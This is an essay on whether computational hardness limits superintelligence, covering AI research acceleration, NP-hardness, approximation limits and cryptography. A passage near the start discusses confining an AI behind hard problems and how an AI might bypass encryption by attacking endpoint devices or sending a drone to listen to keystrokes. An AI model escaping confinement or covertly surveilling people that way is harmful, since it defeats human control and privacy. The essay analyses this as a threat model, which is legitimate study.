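Arguing with gwern in a forum discussion of the essay, lazygraduatestudent, who studies complexity theory, agreed that constant factors, easy average cases and unproved assumptions are valid objections, but said that many problems are hard in practice and also have theoretical reasons to be hard. Predicting chaotic systems may be one. Working out who would win from a random Go position is another, and the commenter would not be surprised if a quantum computer the size of the galaxy couldn't do it before the heat death of the universe.

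That would be little comfort to human players, since the AI could be "consistently crushing humans" without it. The commenter concludes that we should picture a superintelligence as closer to a very fast human than to a god. For example, it might be unable to predict how the world would respond to its political manoeuvres.

They disagreed most sharply about cryptography. In lazygraduatestudent's example, two people communicate by wire, using devices that can only edit and encrypt text. An AI that couldn't break the encryption would need physical access to a device to read their messages. Gwern replied that intelligence agencies get around encryption in exactly this way, by attacking the computers at either end, and that an AI might send a drone to listen to the keyboard. Lazygraduatestudent is right that the cipher limits what the AI can compute, and Gwern is right that this limit doesn't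 keep the messages secret if the AI can get them another way. Similarly, Adams's proposal to confine an AI with hard problems works only if the AI can't escape without solving them, and most of the work would go into closing off the other ways out.

The commenter made a more modest claim about self-improvement than Naam did. If designing intelligent systems is hard enough, "even an AGI might suck at it". People might take 50 years to build a system that thinks as fast as they do, and that system might then take 100 years to improve its design by a factor of two, even with far more computing power. The commenter concluded that a sudden takeoff is "not at all guaranteed".

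These numbers happen to fit the model in which research accumulates. If one period is 50 years and k = 2, getting from level 1 to level 2 takes two periods, or 100 years, and every further level takes another 100. With the additional computing power that the commenter allows, k would have to be even higher. Gwern replied to this part that building AI had been going well for a field about 60 years old. That is evidence about how hard the first system is to build, but it leaves open how hard the next ones are. This is the hardest objection in the discussion to answer from theory, because it depends only on how fast a capable AI would be at AI research, not on which problems are NP-hard.

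### Measurements of AI research by AI

By late 2026 there was some evidence on this. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Its report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), draws on interviews with about fifteen employees and on internal data about benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI.

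Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR measured progress with an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Other ways of analysing the data gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. One possible reason for the drop is that the scores of Anthropic's earlier models understated their abilities, which would make the later improvement look larger than it was.

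METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change. METR tentatively guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, and that other factors were more important in late 2025. Readers can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

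OpenAI's November 2026 report *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* estimates how often the company's AI agents complete research tasks without human help. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the rate for tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. The rate also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

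These results count against the idea that hard problems are already preventing AI from speeding up its own development. In Naam's corrected model, each generation gains less than the one before, but at Anthropic, progress sped up as AI took on more of the research. METR found no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, a finding Mowshowitz (2026) stresses in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculates that superintelligence would arrive within a year if the acceleration compounds, but calls this a naive extrapolation.

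Nobody can infer k from these measurements, though. A benchmark index is not the same as the ability to do AI research, and a different scale would give a different growth rate. People also still did much of the work, and the supply of computing power grew at the same time. METR's evidence comes largely from tasks with clear answers, where AI systems can most easily practise and check their work.

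METR looked for bottlenecks only over the next year, and a year of acceleration can't rule out a later slowdown. Many processes follow an S-curve, which looks exponential at first and flattens out as it approaches a limit. On a standard S-curve, a quantity that has reached a tenth of its limit is still growing at 90% of its original percentage rate, so early measurements would look almost the same as those of a quantity with no limit.

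A slowdown could also come from the parts of research that AI does not speed up. *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) says that AI research has many potential bottlenecks, so overall progress would probably not keep pace with the company's figures on coding and experiments. People at OpenAI still set research priorities and judged which results to pursue. If agents did 80% of the work instantly and people did the remaining 20% at their old speed, research would go at most five times faster. Raising that limit would mean giving agents more of the remaining work, and no hardness theorem determines how much of it they can do.

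## Whether worst-case hardness has stopped practical progress

Complexity theorists have been proving problems NP-hard since the early 1970s, and good tools now solve or closely approximate many practical instances of NP-complete problems. In *AI and Intro Theory* (2025), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, Fortnow therefore treats NP-completeness as "a starting point to try other approaches". He disagrees with what he takes to be the message of a famous cartoon in Garey and Johnson's 1979 textbook on NP-completeness, that anyone who proves a problem NP-complete should give up on it. In the cartoon, an employee who can't find a fast algorithm tells the boss that a long line of famous computer scientists couldn't find one either.

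### Satisfiability

3-SAT is NP-complete, but engineers routinely use satisfiability solvers, for example in computer security. *Complexity no Bar to AI* mentions planning problems that translate into satisfiability instances with millions of variables and conditions.

Most of these solvers use a method called conflict-driven clause learning, or CDCL. The solver guesses a value for one variable and follows the consequences. If it has already guessed that Ana and Ben stay away, the condition "Ana comes, or Ben comes, or Carl comes" forces Carl to come. When the consequences contradict each other, the solver identifies the guesses responsible and adds a condition that forbids that combination. One such condition can save the solver from trying an enormous number of guest lists. The method depends on structure in real instances. In a chip design, a few inputs determine most of the other signals,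 so a few guesses settle many variables.

In 2016 Heule, Kullmann and Marek used a solver to answer whether the whole numbers can be coloured red and blue so that no Pythagorean triple is all one colour, a question for which the mathematician Ronald Graham had offered $100. A Pythagorean triple is three whole numbers that satisfy a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5. The solver found such a colouring for the numbers up to 7,824 and proved that none exists for the numbers up to 7,825, so the answer is no.

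The second of these instances is a 3-SAT problem with 3,745 variables. At that size, the 1.307ⁿ algorithm is only guaranteed to finish within about 10⁴³⁵ steps. According to *Artificial intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty*, the solver took a little over four years of processor time, spread over 800 cores, and produced a proof of more than 200 terabytes. At a billion steps a second, four years is about 10¹⁷ steps, so this instance was evidently far easier than the worst one of its size.

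Better worst-case algorithms may not lead to practical progress. In November 2026, Fortnow predicted on the blog Computational Complexity that no version of the algorithm that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis will ever beat conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL) in practice.

### The travelling salesman problem

Finding the shortest round trip through a set of cities is NP-hard, and Naam used it as an example of exponential difficulty. Held and Karp's method would take about 10²⁵⁸⁶⁸ steps for 85,900 cities. But in 2006 David Applegate and colleagues found the shortest trip through 85,900 points on a computer chip, using about 136 years of processor time. In 2025 William Cook and colleagues found the shortest walking tour of 81,998 bars in South Korea.

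The researchers could prove that these tours were the shortest without comparing them with all the others. Suppose the salesman may travel a fraction of a road, as long as the fractions at each city add up to two (one road in and one road out). A computer can quickly find the shortest such arrangement. Every real tour is also such an arrangement, so no tour can be shorter. The researchers then add conditions that every real tour meets but the fractional arrangement breaks, which raises this lower limit. If the limit reaches the length of a tour they already have, that tour is the shortest. In the worst case the process takes exponentially long, but on many practical instances it doesn't.

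Even when a lower bound on tour length is below the length of the best tour found, it shows how far that tour could be from the shortest possible. *Complexity no Bar to AI* cites a tour of 1,904,711 places around the world that by 2007 was within 0.0474% of the shortest possible. The tour is about 7.5 million kilometres long, so a perfect one would save at most 3,600 kilometres. In this case, accepting an approximate solution avoids the difficulty of finding the exact shortest tour.

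### Protein folding

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. In a common simplified model, the chain is a string of beads on a grid, and the task is to fold it so that as many of the water-repelling beads as possible touch each other. In 1998 Bonnie Berger and Tom Leighton proved that this task is NP-hard in three dimensions, and another group proved the same for two dimensions. Naam listed some forms of protein folding among the exponentially difficult problems that designing a mind might resemble.

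In 2020, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 entered a competition to predict protein shapes that laboratories had measured but not yet published. Its median error for protein backbones was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom. The next best entry had a median error of 2.8 ångströms.

AlphaFold predicts the shapes of natural proteins, which is different from the theorem's problem of finding the lowest-energy fold of an arbitrary chain. Its designers trained it on the shapes of known proteins, and it compares each new protein with its relatives in other species. If two distant positions in the chain tend to mutate together, for example, they probably touch in the folded protein. AlphaFold does worse on proteins with few known relatives, because it has fewer sequences to compare. Natural proteins are also a special set of instances. They fold in our cells, often in less than a second,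 and a chain that folded too slowly would be useless to an organism.

### Go

In 1983 John Robson proved that deciding who wins from a given Go position on an n × n board, under Japanese rules, is as hard as generalised chess, so no polynomial-time algorithm can solve it even if P = NP. People were pessimistic about computer Go less because of this theorem than because of the number of possible moves. The astrophysicist Piet Hut told the *New York Times* in 1997 that it might take a hundred years or more for a computer to beat people at Go.

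In 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol at Go by four games to one. Robson's theorem concerns the difficulty of Go as the board grows without limit, so it implies nothing about the standard 19 × 19 board. Even that board has about 2 × 10¹⁷⁰ legal positions, far too many to search. AlphaGo avoided searching them all by giving up perfect play and using a neural network to choose which moves to examine.

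Strong Go programs still have bad worst cases. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, won 14 of 15 games against a leading program with a tactic that another AI system had discovered. He slowly encircled a group of stones, and the program failed to notice the danger, which a human opponent would probably have seen.

### Training neural networks

Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved in 1988 that training a neural network can be NP-complete even if the network has only three nodes. In their network, two nodes receive the inputs and pass their results to a third, and each node outputs one of two values depending on whether a weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a threshold. The problem is to decide whether any choice of weights and thresholds makes the network classify every training example correctly. They concluded that merely using simple networks would not avoid the difficulty of perfect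 training.

They also gave a case in which a more powerful network was easier to train, which suggested a way around the hardness. The size limit matters here, as it did in Hirahara's construction. Finding three nodes that fit the data may be infeasible, but a network with a node for every example can memorise them. In 2017, Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues gave 50,000 small photographs random labels, and ordinary training still fitted all of them with a network of about 1.6 million parameters. The labels had no pattern to learn, so structure in the data can't explain the success. Engineers had changed the problem by using a network much larger than necessary, and most applications don't need a perfect fit anyway.

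### The argument that machines cannot discover proofs

The hardness results for finding mathematical proofs are much stronger than NP-hardness. In *Artificial intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty*, the philosophers Walter Dean and Alberto Naibo used them in 2024 to argue that open questions will stay hard for computers for essentially the same reason that they are hard for people. They reason from three premises:

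1. Finding proofs is a central goal of mathematics, and the complexity of deciding whether an arbitrary statement follows from given axioms accurately measures how difficult it is.
2. For a wide range of axioms and systems of logic, this decision problem has very high complexity.
3. No computer that we can build and use will decide arbitrary instances of such a problem.

Theorems establish the second premise. With axioms strong enough for ordinary mathematics, the problem is undecidable. Limiting the subject can make it decidable, but solving it can still take an impractical number of steps. Presburger arithmetic, for example, covers whole numbers with addition but without multiplication. An algorithm can decide every statement in it, but Michael Fischer and Michael Rabin proved that any such algorithm needs more than 2 to the power 2ᶜⁿ steps for some statements of length n, where c is a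 positive constant. If c were 0.1, statements of 100 symbols could take more than 10³⁰⁸ steps. This result doesn't depend on P ≠ NP.

In his 1974 paper "Theoretical impediments to artificial intelligence", Rabin suggested that even for rather short statements, the shortest proof would very often, perhaps almost always, be too long to find in practice. Dean and Naibo present their argument as an update of Rabin's.

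Computers had already proved some new theorems by 2024, and the paper examines three examples. In the 1990s, an automated prover took eight days to find a 13-line derivation that settled the Robbins problem, a question in algebra. The second example is the colouring of Pythagorean triples. In the third, a language model took part in about 2.5 million rounds of writing and testing short programs, which produced a set of 512 points in an eight-dimensional grid with no three in a line. The previous record was 496 points.

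Dean and Naibo argue that these were all forms of brute force, in which a computer generates candidates and tests them. The theorems also had a logical form that suits this method, because finding a number with some property proves that one exists. The Riemann hypothesis, by contrast, is equivalent to a statement that *every* whole number has a certain property. A search could refute it by finding an exception, but checking individual numbers could never prove it. Many famous open problems have this universal form or a more complicated one. Dean and Naibo therefore expected the influence of AI on mathematics to be "evolutionary rather than revolutionary", and thought it might be a long time before a machine resolved a high-profile problem by something like brute force.

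The paper also specifies what would count against its argument. It says the argument's relevance would be in question if the problems we care about turned out to be much easier than the worst case. It would also be highly relevant if automated methods had already resolved a longstanding open question, but its authors knew of no high-profile example at the time.

### The October 2026 release

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 papers on 372 open problems in mathematics, all from an unreleased model. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems. The model therefore got results on about 9% of them.

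According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), the model fully solved 63% of the 372 problems and special cases of another 27%. By 10 October, 42% had a complete proof in Lean, the proof checker, and OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others. Counting only full solutions, the success rate was about 6%.

The release is a good test of both claims the 2024 paper made about AI's earlier successes. Only 78 of the 372 results (21%) are counterexamples, which one might find by searching for a single object. Most of the others prove or disprove general statements.

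The amount of computation also looks too small for brute force. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most results came from one prompt to one AI agent. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average at roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking time. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that this is 1 million to 20 million tokens, costing $100 to $1,000. If a page of mathematics takes about 1,000 tokens, 20 million would fill 20,000 pages, enough for a few hundred drafts of a 60-page paper. That is far too few to enumerate possible proofs, since a 60-page proof with just two options per page would already have 2⁶⁰, or about 10¹⁸, variants.

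### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis implies that the number of primes up to x differs from a standard estimate by at most about √x, ignoring smaller factors. One of OpenAI's October papers had already proved a weaker limit of about x to the power 7/8. For the primes up to 10²⁴, the weaker result allows an error of about 10²¹, while the full hypothesis allows only about 10¹².

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, and of a more general version, that he had found with Claude's help. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code, and several independent checkers had accepted it. Two tools had confirmed that the theorem in the code matches the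 statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. Experts had vetted that statement beforehand.

Dean and Naibo had named this as one of the problems whose form was unsuited to brute force. They were right, because brute force did not solve it. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, cites a *Quanta Magazine* report in which the number theorist Filippo Nuccio described the argument as drawing on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. In their 2024 paper, Dean and Naibo had contrasted brute force with this sort of reasoning, which depends on the subject and borrows ideas from elsewhere, and they thought that automated systems still lacked it. They were wrong to expect that machines would go on relying on brute force.

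Alpöge contributed a great deal. *Quanta* described months of repeated, expert-guided work with Claude. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that he guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and that he credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The October release is therefore better evidence of what a model can do with little human help.

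Some mathematicians deny that such a proof achieves the purpose of mathematics. The Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) objects that no human can claim to understand the proof or take responsibility for it, and that AI companies are putting technical validity above clarity and understanding. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, also expects that mathematicians will be satisfied only once they can explain and reconstruct the ideas themselves, which will probably take years. This lack of human understanding is real, but it doesn't support the hardness argument, in which finding a proof means establishing that a statement follows formally from axioms, as Alpöge's proof does.

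The argument fails at its first premise, as Dean and Naibo recognized it might. They wrote that "naturally occurring" open questions might be easier than arbitrary ones, and called this issue one "of considerable import". They knew of no systematic attempt to settle it, although Rabin had drawn attention to it in 1974. Proof discovery is another case in which real instances have structure, because mathematicians tend to ask questions that connect with theories they already have. A system that has learned those theories can use the connections.

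Bounded size also helped. Rabin warned that a short statement can have an enormous proof, and the Riemann hypothesis fits that warning fairly well, though someone may find a shorter proof. According to Torres, Alpöge released only code because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. A computer can check a proof of that length, even though no referee could read it.

### Which hard problems have not yielded

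Listing only solved problems can make hardness look unimportant. For the October release, we at least know the approximate number of attempts, and the model produced nothing publishable on about 3,600 problems. We can't tell how many of those failures are related to complexity theory. Some of the problems may have only very long proofs, and some may have no proof from the usual axioms. Others may need more than a few hours of computing or a better model.

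The success rate also depends on who picks the problems. Leech and colleagues mention that OpenAI had reported a rate of 45% in an earlier announcement. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*, from the research group Epoch AI, criticizes AI companies for disclosing little about the experiments behind their most impressive results. Epoch AI therefore built a public test from a fixed list of 68 problems, with a default budget of $300 per problem. This test counts failures too, but it is also harder because the AI must write its proofs in a formal language.

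P versus NP is the most prominent problem still open. The day after OpenAI's release, Fortnow wrote in *Open No More* (2026) that none of the results brought anyone closer to settling it. In November he still believed that it needs new techniques that AI won't come up with on its own, though AI's proofs have surprised him before and may do so again. Aaronson calls P versus NP "the Final Boss", but wonders how much longer that will be true.

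Other problems are hard when the answer must be exact. For example, nobody has worked out perfect play on a 19 × 19 Go board, although a program solved the game on a 5 × 5 board in 2002.

Some instances lack the structure that a method needs. Suppose 20 pigeons have to fit into 19 holes, one to a hole. This is obviously impossible, but a satisfiability solver has to derive a contradiction from conditions about individual pigeons and holes. In 1985 Armin Haken proved that resolution, the rule of inference underlying CDCL, needs exponentially long proofs for this family of problems. Ordinary CDCL solvers do get stuck on it, even with fewer than 20 pigeons, so the theorem correctly predicts a practical failure. But it applies only to resolution, and a solver with a rule for counting can solve these problems easily.

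Cryptographers make hard instances on purpose. To create a key for the RSA cipher, a computer picks two large primes at random and publishes their product. An attacker who can factor the product can read the messages. Choosing the primes at random is meant to leave no pattern to exploit, an approximate factor is useless, and the user can always pick a longer key. This rules out most of the workarounds that succeeded on the travelling salesman problem and protein folding. In 2020 researchers used about 2,700 years of processor time to factor a 250-digit number, while a typical key has 617 digits.

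### Optiland

Fortnow also makes an exception for breaking codes. In a 2022 article he argued that we were heading for "Optiland", a world where people get the benefits of P = NP without losing cryptography. But he saw serious obstacles at the time. Machine learning seemed unable to add up a long list of numbers or multiply large ones, and no AI system could take one of his research papers, fill in the details and verify the proofs.

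In November 2026 he wrote on Computational Complexity that we are "running out of examples of real-world problems" that still require P = NP. He asked what, apart from breaking codes, anyone could do with P = NP that they can't already do by other means. It is hard to think of a good answer for scheduling deliveries or checking a chip design, and shortening a world tour by the last 0.0474% would be of very little use to anybody.

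Mathematics may be the best answer to his question. In the same post, Fortnow recalls an old joke among complexity theorists that a proof of P = NP would earn $7 million rather than $1 million, because one could use it to solve the other six Millennium Prize Problems. If P = NP, a computer could in theory efficiently find a proof of any theorem that has a reasonably short formal proof. A practical algorithm for this would settle every one of OpenAI's 4,000 problems that has such a proof or refutation. OpenAI's model fully solved about 6% of the 4,000.

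## When partial improvement is itself proved hard

AI systems can sometimes settle for good approximations and keep improving them, which is a common answer to hardness results. This approach worked for the world tour of 1.9 million places, where an error of 0.0474% hardly matters. But for some problems, theorists have proved that even a slightly better approximation is hard to guarantee. For others, typical instances seem to be as hard as the worst ones.

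### Seven eighths of the conditions

Suppose the host's conditions contradict one another, so the host tries to meet as many as possible. This problem is called MAX-3SAT. If every condition mentions three different guests and the host flips a coin for each guest, a condition fails only when all three of its parts fail, which happens with probability 1/8. Coin flips therefore meet 7/8 of the conditions on average, or 875 out of 1,000. A simple polynomial-time method always does at least this well. It decides on the guests one at a time, choosing whichever option leaves the higher expected number of met conditions.

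In 1997 Johan Håstad proved that guaranteeing any fixed fraction of the conditions above 7/8 is NP-hard, even when some guest list meets all of them. If P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee meeting even 876 of every 1,000 conditions on all such instances. In that case, no efficient method has a noticeably better guarantee than flipping coins, which ignores the content of the conditions.

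An ordinary reduction can't establish this, because it might turn an impossible instance into one where all but one of the conditions can be met. Håstad needed a reduction that turns every impossible instance into one where a large share of the conditions must fail. He built on the PCP theorem, which *On the Hardness of 4-to-1 Games with Perfect Completeness* (2026) describes as a frequent starting point for such reductions. The theorem shows how to rewrite a proof in a longer form that spreads any error throughout, so that a checker who reads a few random bits will probably notice it.

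In Håstad's version, the checker reads three bits and tests whether the number of ones is even (or, in some checks, odd). If the original instance has a solution, some string of bits passes nearly all the checks; otherwise, no string passes much more than half. Four of the eight possible combinations of three bits fail a given check, so each check becomes four 3-SAT conditions, each ruling out one of those combinations. A failed check therefore breaks exactly one of its four conditions. If half the checks fail, 1/8 of the conditions fail and 7/8 are met. Håstad needed a further argument for instances in which every condition can be met.

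### Max-Cut and the number 0.878

Now suppose the host has two rooms and wants to separate as many pairs of feuding guests as possible. In network terms, the task is to divide the points into two groups so that as many lines as possible run between the groups. This is Max-Cut, and coin flips separate half the pairs on average. In the 1990s Michel Goemans and David Williamson found a polynomial-time algorithm that does much better:

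1. Give each guest an arrow of length one, starting from a common centre in a space with many dimensions. Choose the directions to maximise the total of (1 − cos θ)/2 over all feuding pairs, where θ is the angle between the two arrows. A technique called semidefinite programming does this efficiently.
2. Cut the space in half through the centre at random, and send the guests on each side to a different room.

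Any division into two rooms is a special case of step 1 in which every arrow points in one of two opposite directions. Separated pairs score 1 and other pairs score 0, so the best total in step 1 is at least the number of pairs that the best division separates. The random cut in step 2 separates two arrows with probability θ/180°, where θ is the angle between them.

| Angle between two arrows | Score in step 1 | Chance of separation in step 2 | Chance divided by score |
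|---|---|---|---|
| 90° | 0.500 | 0.500 | 1.000 |
| 120° | 0.750 | 0.667 | 0.889 |
| 133.6° | 0.845 | 0.742 | 0.879 |
| 150° | 0.933 | 0.833 | 0.893 |
| 180° | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The lowest value in the last column is 0.8786, at 133.6°, usually written as 0.878. The algorithm therefore separates, on average, at least 0.878 times as many pairs as the best possible division does. This fraction is its *approximation ratio*.

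For decades nobody knew whether a better algorithm existed. *On the Hardness of 4-to-1 Games with Perfect Completeness* gives 16/17, or about 0.941, as the lowest ratio that researchers had proved NP-hard to beat. That left a gap between 0.878 and 0.941. The Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002, would close this gap if true.

In a unique game, every point in a network gets one label from a fixed list, and every line between points has a rule that matches each label at one end with exactly one label at the other. If all the rules can be met, finding the labels is easy, because one can guess the label of one point, follow the rules from there, and try another guess if they clash. This method fails if a few rules have to be broken, because nobody knows which ones to ignore. The conjecture was that, with a long enough list of labels, it is NP-hard to tell networks where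 99% of the rules can be met from networks where not even 1% can, and that the same holds for percentages as close to 100 and 0 as one likes.

Khot and three colleagues proved that if the conjecture is true, 0.878 is the best possible ratio for Max-Cut. Their reduction produces networks in which either some division cuts about 84.5% of the lines or no division cuts much more than 74.2%, and telling these cases apart is hard. These two percentages appear in the table's row for 133.6°. Prasad Raghavendra later extended the result to every problem where, as in Max-Cut and MAX-3SAT, the goal is to meet as many small conditions as possible. If the conjecture is true, a version of the arrow method is optimal for each of these problems.

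OpenAI's release of 6 October 2026 included a proof of the conjecture, with a version that Lean accepts. *What the Machine Invented* (Xie, 2026), a survey of the release, classes the proof's central device as new. The device is an encoding with random noise that rarely changes how an honest answer decodes. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes messages from the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for many years and called the construction "some alien craziness". Moshkovitz also reported that the release proves optimal NP-hardness for Max-Cut and the related problems without using the conjecture. So if P ≠ NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee more than 0.878 of the maximum cut on every network.

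A little improvement is possible if no point has more than d lines. In *Optimal Algorithms and Hardness for Max-Cut in Bounded Degree Graphs*, Buhai, Ghoshal and colleagues (2026) give an algorithm that gains roughly 1/d on the ratio, up from the previous best of roughly 1/d². For d = 100, ignoring constants and logarithms, this is 0.01 instead of 0.0001. They developed the analysis of the algorithm in a long interaction with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. They also proved that no efficient algorithm can gain much more than 1/d, although Raghavendra had conjectured a gain of 1/√d, or 0.1 in this example. An AI system therefore helped to bring the best known guarantee close to the limit for efficient algorithms.

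### What a guarantee covers

These ratios are worst-case guarantees. The networks that limit an algorithm to 0.878 come from an elaborate reduction, and a program may do far better on the networks people have in practice. The guarantee also improves on easier networks. If some division cuts 99% of the lines, Goemans and Williamson's method cuts at least 93.6% on average.

NP-hardness also doesn't determine how well a problem can be approximated. For the travelling salesman problem, the answer depends on which distances are allowed:

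- If the cities are points on a flat map and distances are straight lines, one can get as close to the shortest tour as one likes. Sanjeev Arora and Joseph Mitchell independently proved this in the 1990s. Arora's method divides the map into nested squares and lets the tour cross their borders only at certain gates. More gates give a shorter tour but take more time, and for any fixed percentage error the time is polynomial.
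- If the only restriction is that a detour is never shorter than the direct route, efficient algorithms can guarantee a tour less than 50% too long, but getting below some fixed percentage is NP-hard.
- If the distances are arbitrary, no fixed ratio is possible unless P = NP. One could make certain roads so long that any tour using one of them would violate the guarantee, and an approximation algorithm would then have to determine whether a tour can avoid them all.

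Finding the shortest tour is NP-hard in all three cases. Someone who argues that partial progress on a task is impossible therefore needs a theorem about approximation that applies to that version of the task.

### Random 3-SAT

A claim that typical instances are hard must specify the distribution they are drawn from. Random 3-SAT fixes the number of guests and generates the conditions at random. As the number of conditions per guest rises past about 4.267, instances go from nearly always having a solution to almost never having one, so 100 guests can usually satisfy 400 random conditions but not 450. Physicists predicted this value with methods for studying disordered materials. *An upper bound of 4.268 for the random 3-SAT satisfiability threshold* (2026) proves that, in large instances, 4.268 conditions per guest are almost always too many. No one has yet proved that the threshold settles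 at a single value as instances grow.

Well below the threshold, there are so many solutions that a solver soon finds one, and well above it, contradictions appear after a few guesses. Solvers take far longer near the threshold. *Microscopic Structure of Random 3-SAT* (2026) attributes this to isolated clusters of solutions, in which many variables are frozen at one value. A solver that guesses such a variable wrongly can't repair the mistake with a few changes, so it has to backtrack through many combinations.

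Near misses do help a little in finding a solution. In *Faster Random k-CNF Satisfiability* (2020), Lincoln and Yedidia study random instances whose conditions each mention many variables. Their algorithm tries random assignments, counts the conditions each one meets, and searches only around those with unusually high counts, because a solution is more likely to be nearby. This saves a lot of time, but the algorithm still takes exponential time at the threshold, where theorists conjecture the hardest instances lie.

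With longer conditions, there is also a wide range in which solutions almost certainly exist but nobody knows how to find them efficiently. The search algorithm that *Fast Almost-Uniform Sampling of Random k-SAT Solutions* (2026) describes works up to about 2ᵏ ln k / k conditions per variable, where k is the number of variables in each condition, while solutions exist up to about 2ᵏ ln 2. For k = 20, these limits are roughly 157,000 and 727,000. Nobody has proved that instances in this range are hard, even assuming P ≠ NP. The evidence that they are hard is that many people have looked for efficient algorithms and failed.

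### Language models near the threshold

Hazra, Venturato and colleagues (2025), in *Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?*, tested language models on about 5,000 random 3-SAT formulas with up to 10 variables. They presented some as plain lists of conditions and others as puzzles about ordering food for fussy eaters. Most of the models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did well far from the threshold but found a correct answer only about 10% of the time near it. DeepSeek R1, which writes long chains of thought, did better near the threshold than the others did on easy formulas. Its written reasoning resembled a solver's search, with guesses, consequences and backtracking, but it often stopped too early and sometimes made tracking errors, such as considering only 47 of 48 conditions.

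A later study, *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs* (Zhang, Chen and Chen, 2026), examined whether high scores on such tests reflect reasoning at all. Many models call almost every formula satisfiable, which earns a high score if most of the formulas are. The study therefore paired each unsatisfiable formula with a version made satisfiable by a small edit, such as reversing one part of one condition. A model got credit for a pair only if it judged both versions correctly. Always answering "satisfiable" scores 0 on this test, and flipping a coin scores 0.25 on average.

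GPT-5, the best of the 12 models, scored 0.79 with 25 variables. With 50 variables it scored 0.35, and about 80% of its runs didn't finish in time. It still did well on 2-SAT, which is tractable, with 50 variables. OpenAI has released stronger models since, so these scores are out of date as a measure of what AI can do.

Both studies measured how reliably a model can carry out a long search in writing. Their formulas were too small to be intractable. Ten variables have only 1,024 possible assignments, and the 1.307ⁿ algorithm handles 50 variables in under a millisecond. An agent that can run code could pass all of these formulas to MiniSat, the conventional solver that both studies used to check the answers. Proving that a random instance near the threshold has no solution becomes impractical at several hundred variables, although solvers cope with industrial instances that have millions.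 An AI system that wrote a better solver might raise that limit somewhat, but nobody knows a method that would remove it.

### Ciphers

Cryptographers need problems that are hard on average, and they also want partial success to be worthless. A host can see that a guest list meeting 99% of the conditions is nearly right. But decrypting a message with a 128-bit key that has one wrong bit produces gibberish that looks just like the output from a completely wrong key, so an attacker can't improve a guess step by step.

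Mathematicians have proved that one kind of partial success against the RSA cipher is as hard as complete success. In 1988 Werner Alexi and colleagues showed that anyone who could guess the last bit of an encrypted message noticeably more often than half the time could efficiently recover the whole message, by guessing the last bit of many altered versions of it and combining the answers. An AI system that guessed that bit correctly 51% of the time could therefore be used to break the cipher, so if recovering messages is intractable, reaching 51% is too.

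The proof assumes that RSA is hard to break, which nobody has proved. Proving P ≠ NP wouldn't be enough, because it concerns only the worst case. Lattice cryptography, which uses regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions, has a closer connection to worst cases. In 1996 Miklós Ajtai proved that an efficient method for certain random lattice problems would also give approximate solutions to related problems on *every* lattice. The approximate versions are sometimes provably hard too. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* includes a proof that it is hard to find even roughly the closest grid point to a given location, with an allowed error factor that grows as a certain power of the number of dimensions. But cryptography relies on hardness at larger factors, and there is strong theoretical evidence that approximation within those factors is not NP-hard.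 The security of lattice ciphers would therefore still be an assumption even if someone proved P ≠ NP.

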